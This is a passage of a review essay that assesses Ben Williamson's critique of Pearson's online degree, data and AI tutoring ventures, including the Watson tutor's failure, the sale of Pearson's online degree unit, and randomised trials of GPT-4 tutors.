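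Universities had alternatives. MacKenzie (2018), in *A Tipping Point for OPM?*, reported that college officials were increasingly uneasy about fee-sharing and long contracts, and that new companies had begun charging separate fees for particular services. Pearson said in its sheet that universities could also buy its services separately, but warned that this might cost more in the end.

### Rankings and student data

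Williamson also uses OPM as evidence about performance evaluation. Pearson told universities that its online programmes could improve their rankings. Meanwhile, British and American policymakers were judging universities partly by their graduates' earnings, and Pearson was building its products around employability. Williamson sees a circular process in which the company helps to define what makes a degree valuable, offers to measure that value, and sells services that it promises will improve the results. The marketing material supports this account of Pearson's aims but doesn't show that the promised improvements happened.

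Williamson also expects the platforms to give Pearson detailed data about students, which it would need for "platform capitalism" to describe its business. But the OPM income he documents came from tuition fees, and he doesn't show Pearson earning money from the data these degrees produced. His summary for Education International reports that the British government gave Pearson legal access to the national dataset on university students, which led to concerns about privacy and commercial use. Williamson's *The platform university* contains a stronger example of data creating value, from another company. Turnitin used students' essays to train its plagiarism detector, which it then sold back to universities. A buyer paid $1.74 billion for Turnitin.

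According to Pearson's annual report, OPM brought in £234 million in 2018, about 6% of the company's sales, while courseware, which includes textbooks, brought in 49%.

### What Williamson thinks will follow

Williamson draws five implications for universities. The first two are worries he had already raised about schools: officials could use live data to audit and compare universities, and the people who design the software would influence what counts as learning.

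His third implication is that machines may take over parts of teaching. He borrows the term "robot pedagogies" from the legal scholar Elana Zeide for systems that analyse students' work, recommend what to do next and adapt the course to them. Lecturers would have to fit their work around the software. Pearson wanted to personalise its courses, but Williamson presents the replacement of lecturers as a possibility and has no case in which Pearson's software did this.

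Fourth, if universities and governments judge a degree by the salary it leads to, subjects that pay badly will look like failures even when the teaching is good. Finally, public universities will come to rely on private infrastructure. The OPM contracts make this the best supported of the five. A university that hands over recruitment for ten years may find it hard to take it back, whatever happens to the company's software.

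### Effects on universities

The limits of documentary evidence matter more here than in Williamson's earlier studies because performativity is a claim about effects. He needs to show that universities or students acted differently because of Pearson's surveys, forecasts and platforms. The signed contracts show that some universities bought the service, but not why they bought it or what they would have done otherwise.

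Komljenovic and Robertson (2016), in *The Dynamics of ‘Market-Making’ in Higher Education*, applied the same theory inside a research university in England, which they call Newton. They read its documents and interviewed 17 people, mostly managers in its administration. One interviewee recalled that about ten years earlier nobody there had used the word "marketing". The researchers found plenty of friction and misunderstanding. They also found that the university itself was creating markets, for example by selling degrees to overseas students and hiring out its buildings.

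Newton's accounts suggest another explanation for some of what Williamson describes. Between 2002 and 2013, money from the English funding council fell from around 35% of the university's income to around 20%, while tuition fees rose from around 15% to around 30%. A university in that position has good reasons to look for more fee-paying students, with or without Pearson's encouragement. Williamson acknowledges the role of government policy, but because he studied only the company's side, he can't separate Pearson's influence from the pressures that made universities want its help. Interviews with the universities that signed, and with some that refused, would have helped him do this.

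### Two related studies of Pearson

Riep (2017), in *Fixing contradictions of education commercialisation*, studies Pearson's promise to prove that its products work, which the company called "efficacy". Pearson used a four-colour scale to rate products on their intended outcomes, the evidence, the plan and the company's capacity to deliver. Riep argues that this helped Pearson build a brand and calm worries about selling education for profit. Williamson draws on this argument, but Riep spends more time on whether the numbers measure what Pearson said they measured.

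One example is CTI, a private college group that Pearson owned in South Africa. Pearson reported that 68% of CTI's graduates went on to work, including voluntary work, or to further study, but disclosed that only 25% of graduates had answered the survey. If those answers were accurate, the true figure for all graduates could be anywhere from 17% to 92%. Riep also notes that Pearson planned to use exam results as evidence for its products while setting and marking many American exams itself.

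Sellar and Hogan (2019), in *Pearson 2025*, focus mainly on schools and cite "Intelligence Unleashed". They worry that Pearson will turn knowledge about learning into private property and reduce the need for trained teachers. Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, published both their report and Williamson's summary of his findings. The federation has an interest in opposing the automation of teaching. The report carries a note that the views are the authors' own, and readers can check most of its evidence in Pearson's publications.

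Sellar and Hogan acknowledge that Pearson doesn't call for replacing teachers, although they later write that it "is reducing the need for trained teachers" without giving figures for any jobs lost. Their discussion of data is more useful. They point out that "Intelligence Unleashed" recommended sharing data but didn't discuss Pearson's own, and they quote Pearson's statement that it was a "steward rather than the owner of student data", bound by its contracts with institutions and learners. Under such a contract, a university might keep legal control of its students' records while Pearson used them to improve its products.

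## What business results and classroom trials have shown since

### The Watson tutor

In October 2016, eight months after publishing "Intelligence Unleashed", Pearson agreed with IBM to add an AI tutor to its college courseware. The tutor would run on Watson, the IBM system that beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011. According to IBM and Pearson's *IBM Watson Education and Pearson to Drive Cognitive Learning Experiences* (2016), a student stuck on a biology chapter could ask Watson about it in ordinary language. Watson would answer, give hints, and ask questions to check the student's understanding. Instructors would learn which students needed more help. The companies meant to offer the tutor to "millions of college students and professors", and hoped it would keep some students from dropping out.

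Rose Luckin welcomed the plan, saying in Times Higher Education's *Elementary, Watson?* (2016) that a really good AI system could handle the basics and leave teachers to do the more complicated teaching. Pearson's Tim Bozik was more modest than the press release and called the tutor "very much a supplementary resource". *Pearson to Add Watson Smarts to Online Courseware* (Schaffhauser, 2016) described an encouraging precedent, a Georgia Tech course in which a Watson-based assistant had answered students' forum questions without their knowing it was an AI. But that task was easier than tutoring, because the assistant's builders had given it every question ever asked on that forum, and many questions probably came up every year.

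Williamson responded in November in his Connected Learning Alliance essay, warning that both companies depended on selling a vision of the future that the technology might not live up to. He said the tutor might learn bad habits, as a Microsoft chatbot had, or discriminate against some groups of students, and that IBM would hold intimate details about students on its cloud. The price would be high, giving an advantage to students whose colleges could pay. He still expected the partnership to bring Watson into education "at huge scale", because so many colleges already used Pearson's courseware.

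That didn't happen, although Pearson and IBM did build a tutor, which Pearson embedded in Revel, its digital courseware, to chat with students about key concepts as they read. In November 2017 the companies invited conference-goers to see their "incredible progress", according to Educause's *Sneak Peek/Flash Talk*. Fast Company Middle East's *Years before ChatGPT, one of the creators of IBM’s Watson* reports that a pilot version ran in an online psychology product in 2018. But Satya Nitta, who led the work at IBM, told Toppo (2024), in *A Cautionary AI tale*, that the tutoring project was essentially dead by 2017, so the pilot seems to have continued after the larger effort had ended. IBM had put more than $100 million and 130 technologists into AI tutoring, including work with the makers of *Sesame Street*.

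Kristen DiCerbo, who co-wrote the "digital ocean" report, spent more than a year on the tutor at Pearson. She recalled that about 20 colleagues trained Watson on thousands of students' answers to textbook questions, and had to coax instructors into rating those answers. The tutor coped with the first few questions, but when a student asked something unexpected, it had no answer or gave one that made no sense. Nitta's team found that some students just typed "IDK" and others wrote less and less.

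Nitta concluded that the tutor had "little to no discernible impact" on learning. Toppo doesn't report the test results behind this conclusion. Nitta also had a commercial reason to think tutors were the wrong product, because he had by then founded a company selling AI assistants for teachers. DiCerbo had the opposite incentive, since by 2024 she was working on an AI tutor at the nonprofit Khan Academy, but she also remembers the project as a failure.

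Williamson was right about the hype but wrong about the scale, apparently because he trusted the press release's description of Pearson's reach. Pearson's digital products reached 13 million American college students a year, but that figure showed only how many people it could offer a tutor to. His warnings about discrimination, privacy and unequal access were barely tested, because the product didn't spread.

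The failure also weakens Williamson's argument about gatekeepers, because holding the data gave Pearson and Knewton less power over learning than he had feared. Pearson had the textbooks, the students' answers and a wealthy partner, and still couldn't produce a tutor that worked. Knewton, whose software once powered many of Pearson's products, did no better, and its owners eventually sold off its assets.

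### The sale of the online degree business

In March 2023, Pearson agreed to sell its online program management (OPM) business, which built and ran universities' online degrees, to the private equity firm Regent. Under the terms reported in RTÉ's *Pearson agrees to sell online unit to Regent*, Regent would pay Pearson 27.5% of the unit's adjusted earnings each year for six years, plus a share of the proceeds if it later sold the unit. Pearson would get nothing for loss-making periods, according to Sharecast News' *Pearson sells POLS business to private equity firm Regent*.

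Pearson was in a weak bargaining position. The unit lost £26 million on revenue of £155 million in 2022; OPM revenue had been £234 million in 2018. EdScoop reported that Arizona State University, one of its biggest clients, was leaving in June 2023 after a decade to run its online programmes itself. Ohio University had switched to a rival, Wiley. The analyst Phil Hill, quoted in Subscription Insider, called the deal "somewhat of a distressed sale".

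Two universities left, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that proprietary software locks universities in. But Arizona State is very large and could afford to do its own recruiting, and it stayed for ten years, about as long as the contracts Williamson described. A small university without recruitment staff would find it much harder to leave.

The sale supports Williamson's worry about relying on private infrastructure, in a way he hadn't stressed. Pearson's unit worked with over 450 programmes at more than 30 institutions, according to Higher Ed Dive. Those universities had chosen an educational publisher as their partner, but after the sale the unit belonged to a private equity firm with a strong incentive to cut costs.

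### Subscriptions without a single platform

In 2026, Pearson was still trying to build something like the single system it had planned as the Global Learning Platform. Pearson (2026) told investors in July that it had found nearly 150 content tools across the company and over 140 ways of describing, tagging and structuring content. Its chief executive, Omar Abbosh, said the company had historically run as more than 20 small units. Pearson (2026) also reported that, in its 2025 accounts, it wrote £87 million off the value of software it had paid to develop, because it was merging its courseware platforms.

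A company that tags its content in 140 ways also can't easily combine its data on a student, so the all-seeing platform Williamson worried about seems a long way off.

Williamson was closer to right about renting. Pearson's fastest-growing courseware is Inclusive Access, in which a college arranges digital materials for a whole class and usually adds the cost to students' bills unless they opt out. It grew by 20% in the first half of 2026 and made up half of Pearson's core American courseware business. American digital subscriptions grew by only 2% in the first nine months of 2025, according to Pearson (2025). In Williamson's terms, the opt-out charge is a more effective market device than any survey of Gen Z. Access has been replacing ownership, as he expected, but more because colleges sign up whole classes than because Pearson has persuaded a "Spotify generation" to subscribe.

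Courseware now matters much less to Pearson than it did when Williamson was writing. It brought in 49% of sales in 2018. In 2025, according to Pearson's *Annual report and accounts 2025*, the whole higher education division brought in £775 million of £3,577 million, or 22%, while assessment and qualifications brought in 45%. The categories have changed along with the business, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Abbosh also attributes only about 10% of profits to digital courseware and about 90% to assessment, virtual schools and print. "Platform capitalism" describes the smaller part of the business, so Williamson's early work on Pearson's tests and rankings describes the company of 2026 better than his market study does.

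His account of how Pearson creates demand has also held up well. In December 2025, IBM and Pearson (2025) announced a second partnership, this time to build AI learning tools for businesses and public bodies as well as educational institutions. They justified it with Pearson's own estimate that skills mismatches and slow career changes cost the United States $1.1 trillion a year. Pearson has also begun running a certification programme for an AI lab it doesn't name, and Abbosh said the first tens of thousands of people were already coming through. Pearson tells employers that AI creates a need for verified skills, then sells the verification. This repeats the pattern of "Demand Driven Education", but there is now evidence of paying customers. They may have come because AI is changing their jobs, not because of anything Pearson published.

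### Pearson's AI products and its evidence for them

Pearson's main AI products for students are study tools inside its e-textbooks and courseware. A feature called Go Deeper gives students challenging follow-up questions. Study Prep offers videos and practice problems, and a separate assistant helps British teenagers revise for their GCSE exams. The student tools recorded over 5 million interactions in the nine months to September 2024, RTÉ reported, and covered more than 90 titles. The interaction count is a poor measure of how many people use the tools, because one student can account for hundreds of interactions.

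Two products for other customers come closer to what Williamson described. Communication Coach works inside Microsoft Teams and gives employees real-time feedback on how they communicate. Abbosh calls this "ambient assessment". It resembles what "Intelligence Unleashed" proposed as a replacement for "stop-and-test" exams, but it is for office workers instead of pupils. Pearson's clinical division also launched Revibe, a wearable device for people who have trouble with focus and attention. Its whole purpose is to change how the wearer thinks, which makes it a better candidate for brain/code/space than a list of common mistakes with fractions, although a device can change how someone thinks without imitating a brain.

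Pearson relies heavily on its own usage data as evidence of learning. Pearson (2026) announced in May that students using its adaptive practice questions were 90% more likely to reach "initial mastery" of a topic than students using ordinary ones, without spending more time. The analysis covered more than 62,000 students who used Study Prep in autumn 2025. Pearson didn't give the underlying rates, so the figure could mean that 19% of students reached mastery, compared with 10% of those using ordinary questions, or 76% compared with 40%.

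The announcement doesn't mention random assignment either, so the two groups may have differed from the start. According to the announcement, students who set study goals were also 60% more likely to reach proficiency than those who didn't, but students who set goals are probably keener to begin with. DiCerbo and Behrens had warned about this problem in 2014, using the example of first-day logins. By July, Pearson had strengthened its claim, stating in its half-year results that its AI study tools "drive a 90% improvement in initial mastery". This presents a difference between two groups as an effect of the product.

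Williamson's 2017 predictions have proved largely accurate here. Pearson uses the data its software collects as evidence that the software works. It also says its adaptive practice runs on a "proprietary learner model", the kind of component that Luckin and her co-authors had wanted developers to share.

### Randomised trials of AI tutors

ChatGPT and its successors solved the problem that had made Watson fail, because they can respond sensibly to almost any question. DiCerbo noticed the difference as soon as she tried an early version in 2022. Researchers could then test whether students learn more from a tutor that can hold a conversation.

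*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 194 students on a Harvard physics course. Half studied a topic at home with a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4, while the other half covered it in a class where students solved problems together. The next week, the halves swapped. In tests taken straight afterwards, the median gain with the tutor was more than double the gain in class. The researchers estimated the effect at 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, and even the lower figure would lift an average student above about three quarters of the comparison group. The researchers had written worked solutions into the tutor's instructions, so it didn't have to work out the physics by itself.

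Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, got a more worrying result with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. They randomly assigned classes to practise maths with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a version designed to tutor, or only their usual books and notes. During practice, the chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, apparently because they had been asking it for answers. The tutor's safeguards prevented this harm, but the students who had used it did only about as well as those who had practised without AI.

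The tutor's instructions contained the correct solutions, the mistakes students commonly make, and teachers' advice on giving hints. These instructions resemble the domain and pedagogical models described in "Intelligence Unleashed", but they are written in plain English instead of code.

Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi (2025) ran a third trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. The LearnLM model drafted messages to pupils, and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. The tutors approved 76% of the drafts with little or no change. Pupils who had this help then solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils whose human tutors worked without AI. The team called the trial exploratory, and the sample was small, so the gap could shrink in a larger one.

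GPT-4 is far weaker than the models of 2026, so the first two trials probably understate how well a current tutor can explain things. A better model wouldn't necessarily fix the problem in Turkey, because students would be even more tempted to copy from a chatbot that is always right. The trials were also short, and students used the tutors because their lessons required it. Nitta's students lost interest when left to themselves, and he says he would change his mind about AI tutors only after several years of large-scale independent research. "Intelligence Unleashed" described companions that would stay with learners for life, which none of these trials tested.

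None of the three trials tested a Pearson product or was designed to answer Williamson's questions about ownership. They do show how control might be divided. In the Turkish trial, teachers' knowledge shaped what the tutor did, but OpenAI owned the underlying model and could change or withdraw it. Even if a tutor greatly improved every pupil's progress, a company could still hold the pupils' records.

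### Williamson on generative AI, and Downes's objection

Williamson's recent work extends this point from Pearson to the companies that supply it. In a keynote published as the National Education Policy Center's *Critical Keywords of AI in Education* (2024), he argues that education software now runs on the services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so schools that adopt it also come to depend on those companies. He adds that a platform's owner can profit by charging subscriptions and by collecting data that helps to build the next product. Pearson's own reports support much of this. Pearson lists all three technology companies as strategic partners, and although Williamson once described it as a gatekeeper, it now has to rent some of the technology its products run on.

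Stephen Downes thinks much of Williamson's general critique of AI in education is aimed at claims nobody makes. Williamson had published 21 arguments to show that AI in education isn't inevitable, beneficial or transformative "in any straightforward way". Downes (2024) went through them and replied that "nobody is actually proposing this". He made the same objection to the argument that AI's promoters ignore context, and he dismissed the fear that AI would weaken students' thinking, saying this "could" happen but nobody had shown that it would.

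The first reply is wrong about the companies. IBM's head of Watson education said in 2016 that "we are changing the way college students learn", and Sal Khan of Khan Academy predicted that AI would probably bring the biggest positive transformation education has ever seen. The Turkish trial has since supplied some of the evidence on students' thinking that Downes found missing, at least for maths practice with a chatbot without guardrails. But Williamson's list also includes a warning about "critical hype", or criticism that accepts sellers' claims about what their technology can do, and his own prediction about Watson's reach is a fair example of it.

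The two men are closer on ownership than the exchange suggests. Downes says he does not mind machines choosing content for him, but he objects to companies doing it because they act in their own interest. He proposes that schools run open-source AI on hardware they own. He compares opposing AI itself to hating a kind of mathematics because companies might put advertisements in calculators.
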